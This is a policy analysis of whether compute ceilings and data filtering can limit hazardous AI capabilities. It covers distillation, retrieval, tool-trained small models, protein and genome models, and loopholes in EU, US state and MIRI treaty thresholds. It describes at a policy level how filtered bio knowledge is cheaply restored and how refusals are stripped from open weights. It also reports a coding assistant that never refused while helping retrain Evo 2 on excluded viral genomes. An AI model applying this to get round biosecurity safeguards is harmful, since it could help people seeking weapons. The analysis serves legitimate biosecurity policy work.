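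Anthropic adds that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This matters most if the distilled model is available only through another company's service, because if its weights are public, anyone can easily remove any refusals it kept.

### What remains after a teacher is withdrawn?

A developer who shuts down a teacher model can't withdraw the answers that other people may already have saved. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, describes foreign buyers acquiring records of other users' conversations with AI models.

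Student models that have already learned from the teacher would also remain, and they can be used to train others. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 among other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If Moonshot's models did learn from American ones, some of that ability may have passed indirectly to Inkling.

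A saved collection of a stronger model's answers is still less useful for training than the working model. It covers only the questions that someone thought to ask, and it provides no feedback on the smaller model's new attempts or mistakes. Withdrawing the stronger model should therefore work best for specialist abilities that nobody has yet tried to copy. Large collections of answers probably already exist for abilities in wide commercial demand, such as coding. It is not publicly known whether anyone holds a comparable collection on hazardous biology or chemistry.

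## Do documents and tools make stored knowledge unnecessary?

Retrieval gives a model documents to read and, unlike fine-tuning and distillation, doesn't change its weights. This can make up for many missing facts, even in a small model, but the model still needs enough general ability to find the right documents and use them well. Retrieval therefore weakens data filtering more than it weakens a compute ceiling.

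### How retrieval works

Many retrieval systems search by meaning because a search for the user's own words might miss the relevant passage. For example, a potter might ask why the glaze has pulled away from the rim of a bowl, while the handbook covers this under "crawling", a word the potter has never heard.

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into passages. A small language model turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*, Kelber, Jobst and colleagues (2026) cut 165,000 scientific papers into passages of at least 800 characters and represented each one with an embedding of 384 numbers.

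The system turns the question into an embedding too and compares it with the passages. A common measure is

similarity = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

where q is the question's embedding and e is the passage's. The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. A score near 1 means that the two texts are about the same thing. With only two numbers each, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and the passage on crawling at (0.6, 0.8) score 0.96, while a passage on kiln prices at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0.

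The system then adds the highest-scoring passages to the model's context, the text the model can read while it answers. The model still predicts its answer one token at a time, but the passages now affect the probability of every token. A more elaborate system, called an agent, can also search again with better search terms, open a web page or run a program before it answers.

None of this uses training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP to read 10,000 tokens of passages, at two operations per parameter for each token. Even if reading counted toward a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the model could read that many tokens about six billion times before reaching it.

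### An open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models they had trained on filtered data could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. They took 1,000 abstracts from the specialist papers they had used for fine-tuning and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from them. The questions were meant to be ones an expert could answer without the abstract, but that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. The models answered the questions once without the abstract and once with it in their context.

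The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They were trained with less than a fortieth of the compute that a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would allow, so a model needs fairly little training to find an answer in a paragraph that contains it. A safeguard added after pretraining, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, made it harder for models to use the abstracts. But no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with retrieval.

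This was an easy test of retrieval because the models always received the right abstract, so they never had to search, and the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had read it. The result still shows that a model can answer questions about a subject kept out of its weights if it is given the relevant text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, treats retrieval as a limit on what any safeguard applied during training can guarantee, and a compute ceiling is one of those safeguards.

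This weakness could even be useful for a model on a company's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could filter sensitive science out of the model and let only trusted users connect it to a database on the subject. But nobody can control which database someone connects to an open-weight model.

Small models do much worse when the passage is less helpful. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models general-knowledge questions, each with a passage that contained the words of the answer. With the passage, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer unaided, or about 21% with more lenient marking. Most of its wrong answers had nothing to do with the passage.

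Pandey's test was harsh because it used compressed models and required short, exact answers, and because a passage can contain the words of an answer without explaining it. In the open-book test, models only had to pick an option after reading the abstract the question was based on. Small models can probably recognise an answer in a well-chosen passage but are unreliable at extracting one from whatever a search returns.

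Retrieved text can also distract a model from what it already knows. With an ordinary search system, Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.0 points on the 81.5% of questions it had not known, and lost 51.2 points on the 18.5% it had known:

change = 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 points

The loss is smaller when the model knows little about the subject, so retrieval may help a filtered model more than an unfiltered one of the same general ability.

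### Small models with scientific tools

Training a small model to use tools makes a large difference. Four projects did this with 8-billion-parameter models, all in ordinary science. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) trained one version to find answers in scientific papers and another to answer textbook-style questions about DNA sequences with standard software. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to search repeatedly and write long answers with citations. *BioTool* (2026) trained a model to query standard biology databases, and *SciResearcher* (2026) trained one to answer hard research questions, including a set in biology and chemistry.

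| Task | With tools, before training | With tools, after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in papers (Narayanan and colleagues) | 30% | 72% | 67% for the best earlier system |
| DNA sequence questions (Narayanan and colleagues) | 1% | 86%, by majority vote of 32 attempts | 87% for the best earlier result, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Long research answers (Shao and colleagues) | 31.9 | 65.6 | 64.9 for OpenAI Deep Research |
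| Biology database queries (*BioTool*) | 54.8 | 91.2 | Lower scores for much larger models |
| Hard biology and chemistry questions (*SciResearcher*) | 8.1% | 19.5% | 10.7% for an untrained model four times the size |

Before this training, the models often used their tools badly. Shao and colleagues' starting model averaged 36.5 when it was given search results, but only 31.9 when it had to run the searches itself.

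A small organisation could afford this training. Shao and colleagues used sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Their final run took 27,000 chip-hours, or about ten weeks. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the run used about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of the estimated training compute for the original model, Qwen3-8B. The finished system costs about a fifth of a cent per question on the scientific-literature test, compared with about $1.80 for OpenAI's system.

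The original models could also have been trained under a compute ceiling. Training Qwen3-8B took more than 10^24 FLOP but far less than 10^25. Narayanan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so even the lower ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed it.

However, some of the improvement came from distilling stronger models rather than from retrieval. Shao and colleagues first trained their model to imitate GPT-5's searches and answers, and Narayanan and colleagues first trained theirs on a larger model's successful attempts.

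The scores also overstate how good these small models are at science. The model from Shao and colleagues beat its own teacher, GPT-5, which averaged 51.3 with the same search tools. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to understand science better than GPT-5. It probably learned to write the kind of thorough, well-cited report that scores well under the marking schemes.

The results of Shao and colleagues' model on a different test support this. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) measures how closely a model's conclusions match the facts in reference conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their model scored 0.145, while a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.248 in the same setting. Tools barely helped the general-purpose model, which scored 0.228 without them.

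Narayanan and colleagues report that their small model was more accurate than human experts on both kinds of question, but they acknowledge that the experts did not have the same software as the model. The experts cost between $4 and $12 per question, while one attempt by the model at a DNA sequence question cost less than a tenth of a cent.

*OpenScholar* (2024) compares written answers more directly. The system searches 45 million open-access papers, according to *Now in Nature* (2026) by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which helped develop it. Experts compared its answers with those written by other experts. They preferred the system's answers 51% of the time when it used an 8-billion-parameter model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, a much larger model. Without retrieval, GPT-4o's answers were preferred only 31% of the time. A small model with retrieval can therefore be more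 useful for this work than a large model without it.

### Why a stronger model gets more from the same documents

Kelber and colleagues gave two models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, biomedical questions to answer with yes, no or maybe. Without a passage to read, the smaller model was 64.4% accurate and the larger one 64.8%. With the relevant text from the right abstract, the larger model's accuracy rose to 75.6% and the smaller model's fell to 62.4%. On a second measure, F1, both models scored lower with the passage, but the smaller model's score fell about three times as far. Kelber and colleagues conclude that retrieval and model size are "complementary rather than interchangeable".

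The gap is larger when the model has to analyse evidence as well as read it. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses 25 tasks based on biomedical studies that appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the results. The models answered first from general knowledge and then with the study's data and software tools.

| Model | General knowledge only | With data and tools |
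|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 50.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | 24.0% | 74.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% |

The last five models passed nearly the same share of tasks from general knowledge alone, but their scores with data and tools ranged from 56% to 81%. Prior knowledge of the findings can't explain that range, so most of it probably reflects how well the models work with evidence. The models' exact ranking is uncertain because there are only 25 tasks and some scores varied by more than ten points between repeats. *BioStudyBench* also cautions that a correct answer doesn't prove the model worked it out independently.

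A stronger model can write better searches, notice when a passage doesn't apply, and combine results from two papers that use different terms. If the potter's handbook lists several causes of crawling, a model that understands how glazes shrink can rule some of them out, while a weaker model may repeat the whole list.

The largest models don't always gain the most, though. *SePer* (2025), a study of how much retrieved text improves answers, found the biggest benefit in medium-sized models. It suggests that small models absorb the text less well, while large models already know more of the answers.

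A document can supply the specific knowledge that data filtering removes, but not the general ability that a compute ceiling limits. As with fine-tuning, the ceiling protects less as developers get more ability from the same compute, and less still when they train small models specifically to use tools.

### Could a person read the same documents?

O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the hazardous information, a model that uses the tool probably provides little uplift, because a person could use the tool directly.

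This objection is persuasive when one paper plainly states the fact someone needs. But it also applies to stored knowledge, because a person could have read the same public paper that a model learned the fact from during pretraining. So it is partly a reason to worry less about which facts a model knows and more about what it can do with them.

Finding a document is only part of the work. A novice may not know what to search for, which papers to trust or what a passage means. A model may be able to select the relevant papers, combine them and explain the result.

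The best evidence for this reply is a trial reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). It gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Everyone could search the web, but only some could use language models. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also did better than experts who had the internet but no language models, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

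Access to documents was therefore not enough for most of these novices. But the trial doesn't show that retrieval made the difference. The participants used leading closed models from 2025, which had a great deal of stored knowledge and often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. In one set of tasks, the researchers gave participants the key published paper and think this probably reduced the measured uplift, as we would expect if the objection were right.

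Other evidence suggests that models are still poor at selecting and combining papers across a whole field. Al Kalbani and Schultz (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, compared five AI tools with a published review of a weather pattern. Of the 18 articles that discussed the pattern in substance, the tools found between 4 and 12. Three tools were then given all 102 articles used for the review and still did not synthesise them effectively. OpenScholar's developers also say such systems cannot fully automate this work, according to Nature Asia (2026).

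The reply therefore seems strongest when a novice needs help understanding a few relevant sources, and weaker when the task is to survey a whole literature. To measure the uplift from retrieval itself, researchers would have to give one group the documents alone and another the same documents plus a model trained below the ceiling. Neither the novice trial nor the literature studies included that comparison.

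### What documents leave out

Retrieval can supply what someone has written down, such as facts, measurements, published protocols and known causes of failure. A model that can look these up often doesn't need to have them stored.

Practical skill that papers leave out is as hard to get through retrieval as through fine-tuning. Retrieval also depends on what the user notices. An experienced potter may see from the edge of a bare patch that the glaze was too thick. A beginner may not notice the edge and so leave it out of the question, and no search can recover that missing clue. Similarly, someone can look up in a protocol how long a laboratory step should take, but the protocol can't show them whether they did the step properly.

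Judgement is a partial exception, because a capable model can sometimes work out the likely cause of a failure even when no document states it. That ability comes mostly from the model's training, and documents help only where someone has recorded a similar failure. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss for biology and gave it a browser, the model still scored below experts on both protocol tests.

There is little direct evidence on whether retrieval helps with hands-on skill. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, language models brought no clear gain on the core tasks, and participants who uploaded more photographs to the model were no more likely to succeed. The trial did not test retrieval separately. Retrieval may help a trained scientist from a neighbouring field more than a novice, because the scientist already has the practical skills and mainly lacks the specialist facts.

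## Do specialised biological models show the same pattern?

Biologists also use AI models that learn from protein and genome sequences instead of ordinary text. They mostly show the same pattern. A model that never saw viral proteins predicts them poorly, and less than $80 of further training can give it the ability it lacked. But such a model doesn't produce instructions, so this gain is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could make a weapon than a similar gain in a text model would be.

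### What a sequence model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common amino acids. They write DNA the same way, using four letters. A protein or genome language model learns from millions of these strings, much as a chatbot learns from text. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes two common ways to train such a model. The model either predicts the next letter from the earlier ones or fills in hidden letters from those around them.

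A model that has learned which letters usually fit can also estimate whether a change would damage a protein. Take an enzyme in washing powder. If the model gives a probability of 30% to the usual amino acid at some position and 3% to a proposed substitute, then

score = ln(0.03 / 0.30) ≈ −2.3

The negative score means the substitute looks less natural than the original, which is often a sign that the enzyme would work less well. Researchers can check such scores against laboratory measurements.

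These models return probabilities or, sometimes, new sequences. They can't explain a protocol in English or suggest why an experiment failed. Biosecurity specialists therefore worried at first that chatbots would help novices and biological models would help experts, according to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black. That division is becoming less clear, because a chatbot with the right software can now run a biological model for its user.

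### Cheap to train, expensive to supply with data

Most sequence models take far less compute than any ceiling proposed for general AI. The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained has 3 billion parameters and saw about 315 billion tokens, where each token is one amino acid:

C ≈ 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (315 × 10^9) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 175 times less than 10^24 FLOP. A few models used much more compute. Evo 2, an open-weight genome model with 40 billion parameters, took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited it, but a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would not.

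Compute is also a worse guide to usefulness for biological models than for language models. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape. Yet the specialised models do better on specific tasks, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a survey by NTI, an American security non-profit.

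Data may be the scarce input for specialised biological models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. The protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work to collect. If that is typical, a compute ceiling restricts the cheaper of the two inputs. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong constraint but are unsure how far this holds across different problems in biology.

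### What filtering took away

Maiwald and colleagues at AISI, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere pretrained protein models of five sizes, the smallest with 8 million parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full set of protein sequences and others on sets without viral proteins. The broadest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, and cut just under 5% of the sequences in total. They trained every model on the same number of tokens.

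The tests measured how well each model could fill in hidden amino acids, rank mutations by their effects, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Filtering hurt the larger models more on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged.

The mutation test shows why the harm grew. A score of 1 would mean the model ranked mutations exactly as the laboratory measurements did, and 0 would mean the two rankings were unrelated.

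| Improvement from the smallest model to the largest | Trained on everything | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Greater size improved the filtered models only about a third as much as it improved models trained on everything when tested on viral proteins, but nearly as much on other proteins. Filtering had no clear effect on the smaller models in this test. Small models trained on everything were not very good at it either, so filtering had less ability to remove.

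The losses also varied widely between groups of viruses, which the averages don't show. A single group accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's lost ability to fill in hidden amino acids, and it was the only group with a clear loss on the mutation test. The unfiltered models were also best at that group. For many other viruses the filter removed little ability, perhaps because the model would not have learned much about them anyway.

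### What it cost to restore

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins excluded from their original training data, until each matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They assumed an H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its peak speed, or roughly $3.30 per exaFLOP. The table applies that rate to each of their results.

| Parameters | Filling in hidden amino acids | Ranking mutations |
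|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under 0.04 exaFLOP (under $0.15) | under 0.15 exaFLOP (under $0.50) |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOP ($1–1.50) | under 0.15 exaFLOP (under $0.50) |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOP ($14–15) | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOP ($2–4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOP ($47–79) | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOP ($16–23) |

The compute figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during the training. Even the recovery that used the most compute took less than half a percent of the pretraining compute.

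The middle column gives the cost of recovering performance on proteins from viruses that infect bacteria, together with some unclassified ones. Biosecurity specialists worry most about other proteins, and recovering performance on those took about a third as much compute at 650 million parameters. The $79 figure is therefore closer to an upper estimate than a typical one, although it excludes the work of finding suitable sequences. Maiwald and colleagues think leaving this out is reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data are public.

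Recovery made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap the training had closed.

The cost of teaching a model to fill in hidden amino acids rose about fiftyfold between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, while model size grew only twentyfold. Larger models learned more from each training step but needed to improve more. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but even a protein model the size of Evo 2 would need only very roughly $800 to $2,000 of this training if the cost kept growing at the rates seen in these experiments. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the three model sizes tested, and the researchers trained each model only once.

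### Evo 2 and the coding assistant

For safety reasons, Evo 2's developers did not train it on the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training on some of the excluded data partly restored the missing abilities. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. On one prediction task related to misuse, it scored 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1, so the restored ability was weak.

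*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, from the same year, found that excluded knowledge returned quickly in some cases, and that the filtered model may already have contained some of the relevant information. Some of what Evo 2 appears to learn after training may therefore be knowledge it already had, which the later work only elicited. It is hard to tell how much, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues trained their pairs of models partly to allow this kind of comparison.

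This kind of work used to require experience in computational biology. In March 2026, Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the Evo 2 experiment using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which did most of the difficult work and never refused. She took one weekend and spent about $760, whereas James Black, an expert who had worked on the original study, had needed several weeks. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published the account, which Lukosiute wrote with Black and Luca Righetti.

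The comparison somewhat overstates how much the assistant helped. By 2026 other researchers had published code for retraining Evo 2, which Black did not have, and Lukosiute already knew how to train AI models. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge both points and say a firm estimate would need a trial with a control group. They still think coding assistants almost certainly make the task easier, which seems right.

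The retrained model was not impressive, however. Righetti and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(loss)

and can be read as the number of letters the model is in effect choosing between. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. Before the extra training, Evo 2 scored about 3.6 on the excluded viruses, barely better than guessing. Afterwards it scored 2.44 on the sequences it had trained on but only 3.09 on sequences it had not seen, and the second improvement was not statistically significant. The model may mostly have memorised its new training data. It was still improving when Lukosiute stopped, so a longer run might have achieved more.

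Righetti and colleagues, in a post that gives their own views and not GovAI's, judge the risk of misuse from Evo 2 "most likely low" even after such training, because other public models already do better. Like OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss, this compares one model with its rivals, so it would not apply to a future model that was clearly the best in its field. They worry about such a model if filtering is its only protection.

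Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of biological models that are not large language models.

### What carries over to language models

The protein experiments agree with the most important finding from research on filtering in language models, that a small amount of further training can restore capabilities lost to filtering. Seeing this in such different data makes it less likely that the language-model results depended on some peculiarity of medical papers or multiple-choice questions.

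The trend with model size is less certain to carry over. Larger protein models needed a greater share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while the medical language models that Rathi and Radford trained needed a smaller share. Nobody has established why. The two studies differed in the kind of model, the filters, and how the amount of training data increased with model size.

Protein models also had an easier task. The missing data were public and already in the right form, and the models were trained on the same kind of prediction that the tests measured. Training on papers doesn't give a language model that kind of practice in troubleshooting, and $79 would not cover the work of assembling material that does.

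Above all, the tests measure only prediction. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark relates better scores on viral proteins to a greater risk of harm. A model could regain all its lost performance on the mutation test without making any real weapons project easier. Someone would still have to choose a useful sequence, make it and test in a laboratory whether it worked as predicted.

When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, which suggests that the models needed data on a particular family to predict it well. Restricting access to new and sensitive data might therefore protect better than filtering public data, which anyone can add back.

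### The separate American threshold

The United States briefly had a compute threshold for biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (text on govinfo) required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order required companies to report these models but did not cap their training compute. The thresholds were meant to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a more careful definition.

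Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written while the order was in force, identified a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap that was trained with about six times the compute set by the lower threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The largest model in the study by Maiwald and colleagues would have used about one-eighteenth of the threshold amount.

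Epoch AI also noticed that the word "primarily" leaves a gap in the reporting requirement. A developer could train a general model with 10^25 FLOP on data that included all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still not have to report it, because most of the training data would be ordinary text.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Evo 2 came out the next month, trained with more than twenty times the compute that would have triggered a report under the order. Trump's June 2026 order sets up a voluntary review of advanced models, selected by their cyber abilities.

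Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that the EU's rules for general-purpose AI may not cover the protein model ESM3-large because it does not generate human language, even though its training compute, about 10^24 FLOP, is high enough to qualify.

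## Can a ceiling be written to cover later training?

A law can count later training towards a compute limit, and the EU, California and New York already do this in some form. These rules work against large retraining runs, but the specialist training in the experiments above used far too little compute to trigger them, and retrieval involves no further training. A government worried about weapons would therefore also need other controls.

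### What the draft agreement limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's ceiling in a proposed treaty that the United States and China would lead. No government has adopted it. MIRI's May 2026 summary gives the same limits.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
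| Training above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100 chips | Registration, in a monitored facility |

Governments would have to enforce these limits on everyone in their territory. They would have 120 days to find and register the clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Developers who wanted approval for a run would have to show inspectors all their code and training data.

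The chip rule is meant to make the training limits enforceable. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. (The four years given earlier assumed higher-precision arithmetic, which is slower.) At their rate, the same chips would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks, so someone with an unregistered cluster could exceed that limit much more easily than the main ceiling.

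The separate, lower limit on post-training exists because of models that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had released the weights. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using these models but can prevent large modifications to them. Without the lower limit, someone could add almost 10^24 FLOP of training to a model that was already well above the ceiling.

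The authors explain the limit in terms of older models, but their definition of post-training also covers new ones. The limit would therefore restrict developers who rely on reinforcement learning. Reflection AI's reinforcement learning for Beam, which used roughly seven million chip-hours, would very probably have been illegal even if Beam's pretraining had been within the ceiling.

The draft is weaker against many small runs. Its limits apply to each training run, and the article on training has no explicit rule for adding successive runs together. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP total more than 10^23, yet a developer would not have to report any of them. Inspectors might decide that the twelve were one run, but they would first have to find out about them.

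Distillation is a larger omission, as the articles on definitions, training, chips and research never mention it. Inspectors could in principle object to a teacher model's answers in the data for a run above 10^22 FLOP, because such runs may use only techniques on an approved list. However, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that monitored runs could use methods that existed before the agreement, which include distillation. People could also keep using older models above the ceiling, and these would be the obvious teachers.

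Even a perfect rule for adding up runs would miss specialist training that uses little compute. The fine-tuning on specialist papers in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly 1/800 of the monitoring threshold. A home computer with a tenth of an H100's speed could in principle do that much arithmetic in about three days. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such training would mean monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

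MIRI's draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, which MIRI defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the draft. MIRI mentions biological weapons among the other risks that a halt would reduce. It says that current frontier models are not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense", but notes that AI companies can no longer rule out substantial help to novices with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI treats those warnings as a reason to set the ceiling conservatively, whereas a government concerned about weapons would see such help as the danger it needs to prevent.

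The difference in aim also affects what the draft exempts. It restricts research that makes general training more efficient, because that would weaken the ceiling. But it permits and encourages AI research for particular applications, including drug discovery, and allows exemptions from the training limits for medical technology. These exemptions make sense if the worry is a superhuman general intelligence, but they would need much closer examination if the worry is competence in biology.

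### What the laws in force count

The three laws below let developers train models of any size, so none of them sets a ceiling. Crossing the threshold brings duties such as assessing risks, publishing safety information and reporting serious incidents.

| Law | Does later training count? | Who is responsible? | What escapes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, up to deployment | The provider, or someone who modifies the model heavily | Smaller changes by others, the teacher's own training, retrieval |
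| California, above 10^26 | Yes, including later fine-tuning | The developer, with more duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million | Models below 10^26 however capable, the teacher's training, retrieval |
| New York, above 10^26, from January 2027 | Yes, in nearly the same words | As in California | As in California |

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a model is presumed to pose systemic risk depends on the "cumulative" compute used to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos point to a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which says that this total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before deployment. They are unsure whether the total includes every small amount of fine-tuning.

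Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would capture a little of the compute behind distillation. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter teacher, the student's total would probably include the 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP used to run the teacher, but probably not the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train it, since the Act does not address the reuse of models.

A different, indicative test applies when someone else trains the model after deployment. The European Commission's guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original compute is unknown, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

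The two tests leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. But the original company counted only its own training before deployment, and the other company used 31% of the original compute, just under a third, so it isn't clear that either has the duties that apply above the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk, so the gap matters most for models it doesn't know about.

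California's compute threshold covers the initial training plus later fine-tuning and other modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York copied that approach. The law firm Cooley warns in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could push a model over the threshold even if pretraining did not.

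It is less clear who would then be responsible. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes in the total the original run and any modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that a person has used or intends to use. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the second company has produced a model above the 10^26 threshold without using that many operations itself. A court could read the law as making either the second company or nobody responsible.

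The size of the threshold matters more than this ambiguity. Every open-weight model in the earlier table was trained with about a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold or less. A second party could double the training compute of any of them and still have no duties under either state's law.

New York briefly had a rule on distillation. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original version covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. Cooley confirms that the amended law repeals the distillation clause.

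The clause's $5 million minimum would have excluded most of the distillation that matters here. MIRI puts the cost of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars, so $5 million would buy about 5 × 10^24. At that rate, training the 8-billion-parameter student from the earlier example would cost about $50,000, or about $190,000 including the cost of running its teacher. To cover distillation like this, legislators restoring the clause would have to remove the minimum or set it far lower.

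Two other provisions narrow New York's law. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. That could exclude much of what a model retrieves from published papers, although a regulator might argue that selecting and explaining the papers is a separate kind of help. The law also sets fines only for large frontier developers, so a small company that retrained a huge model would have reporting duties but would not face those fines.

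### Four gaps and the proposed remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote about these problems while President Biden's executive order was still in force, so their American examples refer to a threshold that no longer exists. Their proposals, which would count the compute a developer saves as well as the compute it uses, can still apply to other thresholds.

For fine-tuning, they recommend adding its compute to the total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. They chose this figure by asking how much extra compute produces a measurable improvement in general ability. In the experiments they use, random variation in a model's loss is about 1%, so a fall of 2% is probably real. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, the compute required is

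0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original, an increase of about 14.4%.

This is a sensible way to distinguish a disguised training run from ordinary fine-tuning, and it spares small organisations from reporting every adjustment. But the 2% refers to a model's average loss over general text. Specialist training can greatly improve performance on one subject without changing that average much. The *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning used about 0.06% of the pretraining tokens, roughly 250 times less than the proposed cut-off. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that small amounts can matter, citing a method that improved performance sharply using 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

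They discuss distillation and two similar ways of reusing a trained model in reinforcement learning. One remedy would be to regulate any student model whose teacher model exceeded the threshold. Another would be to lower the threshold tenfold for models made this way, which would bring the EU's down to 10^24 FLOP.

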